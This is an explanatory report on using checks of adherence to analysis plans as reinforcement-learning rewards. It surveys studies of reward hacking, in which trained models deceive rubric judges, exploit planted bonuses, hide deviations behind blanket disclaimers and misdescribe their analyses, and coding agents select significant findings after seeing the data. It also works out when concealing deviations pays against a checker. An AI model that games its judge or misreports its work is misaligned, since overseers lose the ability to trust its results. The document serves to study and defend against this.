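4. **Plant some discrepancies.** Thirty papers would contain only about six real discrepancies per dimension, too few to estimate recall for each one. Make altered copies of papers that the raters found consistent, with perhaps ten changes per dimension, and keep the originals in the test.
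5. **Run the checker and count.** Report recall and specificity for each dimension, and keep real and planted discrepancies separate. Count "insufficient evidence" separately as well, because treating it as "no deviation" would hide the cases that need a person. Then calculate precision at the base rate expected in practice.
6. **Recheck the labels.** Reread every disagreement and a random sample of agreements, without knowing which answer came from the checker. Trace the remaining errors to their causes and fix the most common one.
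7. **Test the revised version on new papers.** Fixing errors on the original 30 makes the checker look better on those papers than it will elsewhere. Repeat a smaller test whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of paper changes.

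## Turning verdicts into a training reward

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best when someone can check the answer, as with maths problems that have known solutions or programs that must pass tests. Data analysis is harder to reward because the right answer is usually unknown, as when the psychologist runs her study to find out how much the sleep app improves mood.

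Developers could reward a model for following an analysis plan, which a checker can judge on real data without knowing the true effect. This avoids the problems of three other approaches. Rewarding a model for reproducing published results would also teach it to reproduce their mistakes. Simulated data have a known answer but often lack the missing values and odd codings of real data. Asking a grader to rate the whole report could reward a poor analysis that is described persuasively. The main weakness of rewarding adherence is that a model can get the highest reward by following a bad plan.

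### One training episode

Suppose developers turn the sleep-app study into a training task. One attempt, or episode, could run as follows:

1. The model receives the question and a description of the data. The description lists the variables, their possible values and the number of participants, but no results.
2. A person or a model writes a plan as separate items, and the training software freezes it. The software stores the plan with a timestamp and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it.
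3. The software releases the data.
4. The model explores the data and submits a script and a report. The software runs the script on a clean copy of the data.
5. The checker compares the plan with the script and the report, and returns a verdict on each item.
6. The software combines the verdicts into one number, which the training algorithm uses to update the model.

The data must also be new to the model. If it memorized a well-known dataset in earlier training, it has in effect seen the data before the plan.

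The software should log every command the model runs in step 4. If the model tries sixteen analyses and reports one, the log will contain all sixteen, even though the final script may contain only the one reported. Journal editors have no such log, so a checker could have better evidence in training than it has in peer review.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study, divided the work in a similar way. Language models wrote and ran the analysis code, while the human author froze and signed every plan and amendment. The paper excluded numbers that failed recomputation. The study did not use adherence to the plan as a training reward, but the same separation of roles would suit a training episode, in which the model should never control the freezing of the plan.

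### Who writes the plan

Researchers who know their fields have already written thousands of registrations, but many of the plans are too vague to violate. Writing new, detailed plans would take a lot of expert time.

Another model could write detailed plans cheaply. The closest evidence on their quality comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical questions using rubrics from different sources. On a sample of HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, the model scored 34.8% after training with human-written rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics that a language model wrote using reference answers, and 32.0% with model-written rubrics produced without reference answers. A model would probably also write better analysis plans if it were given good protocols from similar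 studies.

Developers can also train a model to write better plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write a research plan for each goal. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against a rubric that was not given to the model being trained. In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals. Nobody carried out the plans, so the reward was based only on the written plans.

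*A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) takes a more practical approach to rewarding plans. Two agents, one more capable than the other, attempt each task with and without the plan, and the planner receives a higher reward if its plan helps them. For data analysis, this would require tasks with known answers, which mostly means simulated data.

A model that will analyse data on its own must eventually learn to write its own plans, but it could then raise its adherence score by writing an easy or vague plan. This is a particular problem for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. If each attempt has its own plan, the one with the easiest plan may score highest. Developers could start by giving all attempts at a task the same plan, written by a person or another model. Later, they could let the model write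 its own plans and have a separate grader score each one before they release the data.

### A reward formula

Suppose the plan has *n* items. Let *F* be the number that the report presents as followed, *D* the number of deviations that it discloses, and *C* the number of concealed deviations that the checker flags. A simple reward is:

*R* = (*F* + *dD* − *LC*) / *n*

The credit for a disclosed deviation is *d*, between 0 and 1, and the penalty for a concealed one is *L*. If the report falsely presents an item as followed and the checker catches this, the item counts in both *F* and *C* and adds 1 − *L*. An item that the report leaves out adds nothing, and *L* is subtracted if the checker finds that the script departed from it. Dividing by *n* keeps longer plans from scoring higher just because they have more items. The formula is a variant of the weighted sum over criteria that *A Survey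 on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives for rubric rewards.

Suppose the sleep-app plan has ten items, one of which is "no other exclusions". With *d* = 0.5 and *L* = 2, the model could earn the following:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows all ten items | 1.00 |
| Drops people who skipped a night and discloses it | 0.95 |
| Drops them, conceals it, and the checker misses it | 1.00 |
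| Drops them, conceals it, and the checker catches it | 0.80 |

The credit for disclosure, *d*, is a compromise between 0 and 1. The model would have no reason to follow the plan if *d* were 1, but if *d* were 0 it would have more to gain from hiding deviations and might stick to a plan that clearly didn't fit the data. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such rigidity can be harmful in programming. It studied 21,120 attempts by AI agents to fix software bugs and found that a poor plan did more harm than no plan.

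The reward must not depend on whether the result is statistically significant. Suppose developers added a bonus *b* for significance. If the app does nothing, trying sixteen independent analyses raises the chance of a significant result from 5% to about 56%, so the search would add about 0.51*b* to the average reward. The bonus would therefore encourage the behaviour that plans are supposed to prevent. A penalty for significance would teach the model to miss real effects.

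The reward could also favour significant results by accident if the checker judges reports with a clear finding more leniently. The software should therefore hide estimates and p-values from the checker unless an item requires them.

### When concealment pays

Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever behaviour gets more reward on average, so the effect of the penalty depends on how often the checker catches a concealed deviation. Let *g* be the extra reward from concealing a deviation instead of disclosing it, before any penalty. In the formula above, *g* is 1 − *d* for one item, before dividing by *n*. Let *r* be the checker's recall for concealed deviations and *f* the rate at which it wrongly flags disclosed ones as concealed.

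If the model conceals the deviation, it gains *g* and loses *rL* on average. If it discloses the deviation, it loses *fL* on average to false flags. Concealment therefore pays when *g* − *rL* > −*fL*, or:

*g* > (*r* − *f*)*L*

The penalty has to exceed *g* / (*r* − *f*) for concealment to lower the expected reward. The table gives this threshold for two values of recall. The lower recall is the best single-model result in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's original test, and the higher is from Dude, Liu and colleagues' two-way search system.

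| False-flag rate | Minimum penalty, recall 0.467 | Minimum penalty, recall 0.804 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1*g* | 1.2*g* |
| 0.1 | 2.7*g* | 1.4*g* |
| 0.2 | 3.7*g* | 1.7*g* |
| 0.3 | 6.0*g* | 2.0*g* |

Both recall figures come from comparisons of papers with code, so the thresholds for a plan checker could be quite different. If the false-flag rate were as high as the recall, no penalty would discourage concealment, because the checker would flag honest reports as often as those that conceal deviations.

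Average recall is also a poor guide to setting the penalty. Suppose a checker catches 90% of changed outcomes but only 20% of extra exclusions. If the two were equally common, its average recall would be 55%, which suggests a penalty of about 1.8*g*. But concealing an extra exclusion would raise the model's expected reward at any penalty below 5*g*, so training with the lower penalty would push the model towards extra exclusions. The penalty has to be high enough for the kind of deviation that the checker catches least often, and recall may fall further as the model learns what the checker misses.

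If the penalty were very large, training would respond mainly to the checker's mistakes. With ten items and *L* = 20, a single false flag would subtract 2 points, twice the reward for following the entire plan. Human audits would raise recall only a little unless they were frequent. Auditing one attempt in ten would raise it from 0.467 to about 0.52, even if the auditors caught every concealed deviation.

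Raising *d* reduces the penalty needed to deter concealment. With *d* = 0.8, the gain from concealment falls to 0.2, and a penalty of 0.43 is enough at the lower recall, assuming no false flags. The model then loses little by departing from the plan openly, which may be acceptable because readers can judge the deviation for themselves.

### Results with rubrics and checklists

Several teams have trained models on verdicts from language models, though not on verdicts about analysis plans. Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, each with a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The model being trained wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini scored them. In one version, GPT-4o mini assessed each criterion separately and software added up the weighted results. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

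The single rating worked best overall. Compared with training on ratings made without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For plan adherence, separate verdicts seem preferable, because developers can't set a penalty for concealment if the judge decides how much each item counts. Using one generic rubric for all prompts did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt, which is a reason to take items from the plan instead of a standard list.

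*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method using 130,000 instructions, each with its own checklist. A program verifies some of the checklist items. Training this way improved a seven-billion-parameter model by 5.4%, 6.9% and 6.4% on three tests of instruction following and general helpfulness, while other kinds of AI feedback had mixed results.

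Adding up item scores discards some information, because two attempts can earn the same total by satisfying different items. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a statistical model from educational testing to estimate the quality of each response from its whole pattern of verdicts. Models trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on average than with standard GRPO. The method gives more weight to items that distinguish between the current attempts, which may speed up learning. But a penalty for concealment should stay fixed, because reweighting could lower it below the threshold without anyone noticing.

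The cost of judging depends heavily on how much the judge has to read. If a plan check cost 40 cents, as a RegCheck report did in January 2026, checking 16 attempts at each of 5,000 tasks would cost $32,000. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps, or roughly a tenth of a cent per response. Those were answers to single prompts, which are much easier to judge than a script and a report.

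Smaller judges could reduce computing time. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a judge from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training with it raised a model's score on science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643. With an ordinary judge of 8 billion parameters, the score reached 0.594, and the judge took 10.7 times as long.

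However, higher scores during training can be misleading. In the *Autorubric* experiment, the average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reports a more serious problem with a reward for judging whether evidence is sufficient. The automatic judge used in training marked 56.2% of the placebo group's answers as correct, while separate model raters that were not told which group the answers came from accepted 5.0%. Developers should measure progress with a checker that doesn't supply the reward, and have people read a sample.

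### Models trained to follow plans

No published work seems to have trained a model on adherence to a data-analysis plan. In the nearest example, *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on household, crafting and word-game tasks. In the first of three training stages, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the plans and scored each action 2 if it fully complied with the current step, 1 if partly and 0 if not. They combined this score with rewards for correct formatting and for completing the task efficiently. The second stage rewarded good plans instead of adherence, and the third rewarded only format and task performance.

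Across six benchmarks, the models averaged 69.6, compared with 64.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary version had no plan, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding adherence. More relevantly, one model's adherence rose sharply in the first stage and held steady after the adherence reward ended. Swapping the first two stages lowered performance by 1.6%, and combining all the rewards from the start lowered it by 3.3%. Both differences are small, but they suggest that a model should learn to follow plans before it learns to write them.

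Unlike preregistration, PilotRL revises the plan after every step to reflect what has happened. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the plans, scored adherence and simulated the environment, so a single weakness in that model could affect all three.

In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for following their own plans. The model splits a question into smaller ones, then searches for documents to answer each in turn. The plan reward measures how many words each planned question shares with the model's reasoning at that step, and it applies only when the final answer is completely wrong. Removing this reward lowered accuracy on multi-step questions by 1.7 percentage points for one model and 2.5 for another.

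The team gave full reward to any overlap above 0.25, so the model gained nothing from further copying. Without this threshold, training collapsed after about 90 steps as the model copied its plan into its reasoning word for word. A reward for data analysis should depend on what the script does, because a model can easily repeat the plan in its report.

Other work on planning agents uses rules that would not suit data analysis. *WebAnchor* (2026) describes training an agent to follow a plan but rewarding it only for a correct final answer. Under the scoring instructions in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), extra actions count against an agent only if they interfere with a planned step. If the agent openly revises its plan, the judge scores it against the new one. With these rules, a model could add an exclusion or change its outcome after seeing the data and still get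 full marks.

### Items that a program can check

Some parts of a plan can be checked without a language model. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran four preregistered studies of automatic searches for better prompts and settings around a language model. Before each main run, they froze the plan and recorded its hash and the time. They wrote their decision rules as arithmetic, so that, for example, a simple setting counts as "not meaningfully worse" than a searched one if the lower bound of the interval for the difference in accuracy is above −5 percentage points. An audit recomputed every verdict from its interval, and all of them matched the report.

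| Commitment in the plan | How to check it | Language model or person needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The plan stays unchanged | Recompute the hash | No |
| The freeze comes before the main run | Compare the timestamps | No |
| A confirmatory test has at least 1,000 rows | Count the rows | No |
| The verdict follows from the interval | Redo the comparison | No |
| The code matches a definition in words | Read both | Usually |
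| A change counts as a deviation | Interpret the plan's rules | Usually |

In the third study, one dataset had 977 test rows. The rule required at least 1,000, so Xu and Chen treated that part of the study as exploratory.

Recomputing the verdicts would not reveal a mismatch like one in the third study. The plan called for a warning flag on any search that accepted no new candidate, but the code flagged any search that ended by selecting its starting point. The report therefore flagged four of the 16 searches, when under the plan's definition it should have flagged none. No conclusion depended on the flag, but the same kind of error in an exclusion rule could change a result.

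The fourth study had a more consequential deviation. Xu and Chen had promised to commit lists of hashes for the text of every request before the first call of the replication stage. Instead, they saved the hashes during each evaluation. They disclosed this in an addendum but did not record it as a deviation. After the results were known, a review using the coding agent Codex concluded that it was one. Under their own rules, any deviation made every result in that study descriptive, including five of the 12 claims that had met their criteria, although all 8,426 numbers in the analysis stayed the same.

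A program could have noticed the missing lists and stopped the run. Training software could do the same by withholding the data until every promised file exists. The case also shows why a reward should weight items differently. Breaking a promise about record-keeping matters, but usually less than switching the primary outcome, and the simple formula weights them equally. Developers should set the weights before training starts.

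Many statistical commitments can be made equally concrete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is a preregistered study of references invented by language models. Its plan treats each generated response as one observation, codes a response that declines to cite anything as 0, and excludes only responses that cite nothing but unverifiable sources. The plan also has a rule for choosing which of two statistical models supplies the p-value. A program could check the row count, the coding and the choice of model, as long as the data record which responses qualify for the exclusion.

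Programs can sometimes classify actions too. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues used one to sort the steps of bug-fixing agents into four phases: finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, editing the code and testing the fix. On 320 sampled actions, the program and two human annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99. The program could detect whether an agent had written a test before editing the code, but not whether the test was good.

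For items like these, recall could be close to 1 and the false-flag rate close to 0, so a penalty only slightly larger than *g* would remove the incentive to conceal a deviation. Disclosure is harder to check by program because a report can describe a deviation in many ways. In training, however, developers control the report's format, so they could require a table of deviations with one row for each item and have a program compare it with the deviations found in the script. The language model would then only need to judge the items that a program can't check and whether the rest of the report is consistent with the table.

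## What a model could learn to exploit

A checker that works well on published papers may work badly as a reward. The researchers who wrote those papers had no reason to favour deviations the checker would miss, but training pushes the model towards them. The checker in the earlier example caught 90% of changed outcomes but only 20% of extra exclusions. If training left only extra exclusions, its recall would fall from 55% to 20%, although the checker hadn't changed. This can happen even if the model has no information that a checker exists.

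Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises a score without improving what developers wanted the score to measure. Nobody seems to have tested for it with analysis plans, but several teams have tested for it with judges that grade answers to prompts.

### Higher scores without better answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o mini in some runs, as in Gunjal and colleagues' work, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

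The scores GPT-4o mini gave as the judge kept rising while the panel's levelled off. At each checkpoint, the team looked at the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit. On medical questions, the share of these new credits that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share did not climb and stayed between 15% and 28%. A better judge therefore helped a great deal, but a fair amount of the credit the model learned to get was still undeserved.

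Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. They marked a criterion as met when the answer met only part of it, assumed something that the answer left unstated, or accepted a claim that was merely on the right topic. A plan checker can make all three mistakes. Splitting a plan into single commitments should reduce the first kind but does little about the other two.

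A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will work as a training reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first, but their accuracy differed little after this training. When the team used the judges' scores as rewards to train models, the difference between the two kinds was large. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges got ever higher scores from those judges but lower scores from GPT-OSS-120B.

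Models trained with the reasoning judges also scored well with GPT-OSS-120B, but only because they had learned a way to deceive it. The same method worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, an eight-billion-parameter model beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. The scoring instructions already included a rule against outputs designed to win high scores. A second judge is therefore a useful safeguard, but the same deception can work on both.

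Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to earn the bonus, and its total score rose while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the self-praise run on medical questions, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after, whereas training without a planted bonus raised it to 47.4.

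The exploitation began as early as step 68 in one set-up and as late as step 478 in another, so a short pilot run could easily end before it starts. It tended to begin sooner when the irrelevant feature was already common in good answers. This suggests that a plan checker's bias toward long, tidy tables of deviations would be especially risky, because careful reports often have them.

The most extreme case is in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), where training collapsed into empty answers that the judge marked as about 90% correct. A checker that can read a script and rerun it has firmer evidence than any of these judges had, so it should be harder to fool, though how much harder is unknown.

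### What agents do when asked for a finding

Current AI agents already do what analysis plans are supposed to prevent. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured at 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers let agents explore the data and asked them for one "compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would have been significant about 5% of the time.

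| Agent | Datasets with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Luna did the same on 97% of datasets that the team made from three real economics experiments by shuffling the treatment or inventing one, so the result doesn't depend on the data being artificial.

The analyses themselves were mostly sound. When the team took scripts that Luna had written for a similar simulation and reran them on new data without effects, the scripts gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as valid tests should. The problem came from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Even an accurate checker can't detect this if it reads only the final script and report. It also needs a plan that predates the data or a log of everything the agent tried.

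The Sol, Sonnet and Opus agents adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300. But they never returned the adjusted p-value as the finding, and they gave it in the opening of the report for at most a quarter of significant findings.

The models' behaviour also depends on the task. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the most statistically compelling result from a well-known minimum-wage dataset, Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the smallest of about 30 p-values, and the team detected no selection. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, Luna described its extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", yet it was 2.4 times as likely to choose its final analysis on samples where that analysis looked favourable. A checker should judge an agent by the log of what it ran and ignore its explanation.

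Agents can also distort the conclusion while barely changing the estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to look for the defensible result closest to a hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping margins of error, but the agent's verdict on the hypothesis flipped. A plan that fixes the regression but not the rule for interpreting it would still allow this.

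### Plans that fit any result

A model that writes its own plan could earn the full reward with vague items such as "exclude unreliable responses where appropriate". Developers can give credit only for items specific enough that an analysis could violate them. They can also divide the reward by the number of decisions on a fixed list, such as the outcome, time point, exclusions and test, so that leaving one out lowers the reward. A tougher test is to give the plan to two other models and have each write a script from it. If the scripts keep different participants or produce different estimates, the plan left a decision unspecified. However, a fixed list will miss choices peculiar to one study, such as what counts as a skipped night in the sleep-app trial, and two models may write matching scripts only because they default to the same choices.

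A precise plan can still give a model several ways to claim success. Suppose the sleep-app plan counts the app as effective if mood improves on either questionnaire at either four or eight weeks. With four independent tests at the 5% level, a useless app would pass 18.5% of the time, even though the model followed its plan exactly. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Codex used an "either result counts" rule in one of 20 runs by default and in five of 20 when told to seek confirmation.

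Before the model sees anything, the software can use the data it holds to test how often a plan would declare success by chance. It shuffles the treatment labels a thousand times, carries out the whole plan on each shuffled copy and rejects the plan if the success rate is well above 5%. This needs no judge, but it suits randomised experiments best and catches only branches that a program can execute. It would miss a sentence like "if mood does not improve, we will conclude that users need longer", so someone still has to ask which result would count against the hypothesis.

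### What the model already knew

A model that saw the data in earlier training can write a plan that fits them. If it had read that a sleep app worked at eight weeks but not at four, it could plan to test the app at eight weeks and follow that plan perfectly.

The usual way to keep a model from relying on a remembered result is to use unpublished data or disguise the source. Sonnet 5.5 named the original minimum-wage paper in 18.7% of its logs, so Gunsilius and colleagues gave it a version with different variable names, scales and years. The model still showed no measurable selection, which suggests that recognising the data was not the reason it had shown none before. Searching logs for a paper's title is a weaker test, because a model can recognise a dataset without writing that down. Shuffling the treatment labels makes a remembered result useless, but it also removes the real effect.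 Developers would therefore have to add artificial effects to some datasets so that the model doesn't train only on treatments that do nothing.

Unrecorded trial runs raise the same problem when they happen before the plan is written. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, discusses studies in which language models replace human participants and another run costs cents. She simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the model, prompt and other choices, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

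Researchers who use Vaccaro's template report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. This relies on honest answers. The command log described earlier is more reliable, but it covers only one episode. A model usually attempts each task many times during training, and if the results affect the reward in any way, the earlier attempts are trial runs for the later ones. Using each dataset for only one round of attempts would limit this.

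### Disclosing everything at once

A model could end its report with "some analyses may differ from the plan and should be considered exploratory". If the checker accepts this sentence as disclosure, the model never has to name a deviation. Under the reward formula given earlier, a model that breaks three of ten items would earn 0.85 if it names them, and 1.00 if it presents all ten as followed and adds the sentence.

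The checker should therefore credit a disclosure only if it names the item, what the plan required and what the script did instead. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a similar weakness in medical rubrics, where a stock disclaimer can satisfy a criterion that requires only a warning. The NeurIPS checklist assistant also gave higher scores to justifications rewritten to satisfy it, although the papers themselves were unchanged.

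Specific disclosures can still mislead if they are in the wrong place. An accurate table on the last page does little to help someone who reads only the abstract. The agents that left their adjusted p-values out of the opening would have passed a check for whether the adjustment appeared anywhere. The checker should therefore look at the headline claim separately. A model could also hide one serious deviation among thirty trivial ones, and no simple rule prevents that, because deciding which deviation matters takes judgement.

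### Following a poor plan

Suppose the sleep-app plan compares people who chose to install the app with people who didn't, adjusting only for age. People who install a sleep app may already be trying to sleep better, so the comparison is weak evidence of the app's effect. A model that follows the plan exactly still scores 1.00.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to choose good methods from the honesty to report what they show. It treats both as necessary, but an adherence reward trains only the honesty.

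Rubrics have the same limitation. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete and much longer, but less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults.

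Most plan items are also actions to take, so developers should add prohibitions, such as "no causal claim unless the treatment was randomised". They can have a person or model grade the plan before training starts, much as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics in advance. They can also try the plan on simulated data with a known effect. But a model that grades plans is another judge to exploit. Simulated data contain only the flaws that someone thought to include, so real data may still reveal a problem that no one foresaw.

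### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration works because the researcher can't know the result when filing the plan. That is no longer true when a language model produces the data. Suppose a researcher has a model read food diaries and judge which of two days had fewer calories. She can run the model in minutes, reword the prompt until the answer suits her, and only then file a plan containing that prompt.

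Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to keep a researcher from knowing her results when she commits to a procedure. She develops the procedure on current models, then preregisters it with a rule for which future models qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released afterwards. She can't have tuned the prompt to that model because it wasn't available when she wrote the prompt.

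The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks where they knew there was no effect. One was the diary task, and the other was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. They counted a false effect, or hack, if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the later day in at least 53% of diary pairs. On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) failed in the review task and 32 of 44 (72.7%) failed in the diary task. The team also preregistered a test, in which six of seven hacks failed on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying release. Real effects that the team added to the diary data survived about as well on the next model as on a repeat run with the same model.

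The diary figures use a low bar of 53%, which chance alone would reach about 31% of the time with 100 pairs. The published results include 184 usable combinations of model and settings for this task, and 44 of them reached 53%. A combination picked at random would therefore have missed the bar 76% of the time, about as often as the hacks failed on the next model. So a hack's success on one model was almost no help in predicting its success on the next, which is what the proposal requires. But the remaining false-positive rate was about 27%, so researchers should combine the method with a stricter threshold. At 59%, which corresponds to a conventional 5% test, there were only two hacks, and neither worked on the next model.

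A determined researcher could try to get around the protocol by choosing the most promising combination from past models. This lowered the protection somewhat, but at least 60% of hacks still failed. She could also file many plans privately and publish the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes registrations public. The median wait from a random filing date to the next release is short, at about ten days. The tests covered only two yes-or-no style tasks with 100 items each, so the method may work differently for open-ended answers.

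The method doesn't help when the model only analyses data that already exist. The sleep-app regression gives the same result whichever model runs it, so waiting for a new model doesn't keep the result hidden. But the method could be useful for evaluating a trained model. Developers could commit to using the first suitable judge released after training ends for the final evaluation. The trained model could not have adapted to that judge, although the trick that fooled GPT-4.1 shows that some exploits carry over from one judge to another.

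### Reward or audit

Developers could keep the checker's verdicts out of the reward and use them only to choose which runs people inspect. Training would then not reward the model for evading the checker, so the checker's recall would be more likely to stay at the level measured beforehand.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain a concealed deviation, and the checker has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 10% of the other runs. It flags 170 runs, and people who read those runs find 80 of the deviations. Reading 170 randomly chosen runs would turn up about 17. People should also read 100 randomly chosen runs that the checker passed. They would expect to find about two deviations there, but if recall had fallen to 30%, they would find about eight. Without that sample, the fall in recall would look like an improvement, because the checker would flag fewer runs.

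Reading 270 runs at half an hour each would take 135 hours of human time. If developers discard the flagged runs and train the model on the rest, the reading is no longer only an audit, because the training again favours whatever the checker misses.

For a few important runs, auditors could use a method that doesn't depend on the report at all. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent from the beginning on random subsets of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. They compare subsets where that analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the original with subsets where it doesn't. If *p* is the original p-value, and *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the agent's rates of choosing the analysis again on the favourable and other subsets, the corrected p-value is:

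*p*′ = *pa*₁ / (*pa*₁ + (1 − *p*)*a*₀)

With the minimum-wage data, Luna's original p-value was 0.025. Luna chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsets and 7.2% of the others, which gives a corrected value of 0.043. In the simulated trials without effects, the method cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. The method needed 3,000 reruns for the minimum-wage result alone, and it assumes that the agent selects analyses on a subset much as it does on the full data. It also misses more real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected the effect 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance.

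The argument for a reward is that audits don't change the model's behavior, which is bad enough that catching a sample of the problems does little to solve them. But part of the reward can come from checks that are much harder to sway with persuasive wording, such as whether the plan's hash is unchanged, the row count is right and the script uses the registered outcome. Those seem safe enough to train on now. A language model's verdicts on everything else are better kept for audits until someone has measured how accurate they remain under training.

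If developers train on such verdicts, they should check whether the score still tracks quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A constant bias in either judge can't make one score rise while the other falls, so a widening gap is a warning. The absence of a gap is less reassuring, because the models that learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B scored well with both judges. The paper also proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for a model to specialise in a few easy criteria.

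Developers could make the missing measurement without much difficulty by adapting the planted-bonus experiment. They would deliberately make a plan checker miss one kind of deviation, such as exclusions that aren't in the plan, and train a model on its verdicts. Counting these exclusions in the model's scripts every few training steps would show whether the model learns to exploit the gap, and how soon.
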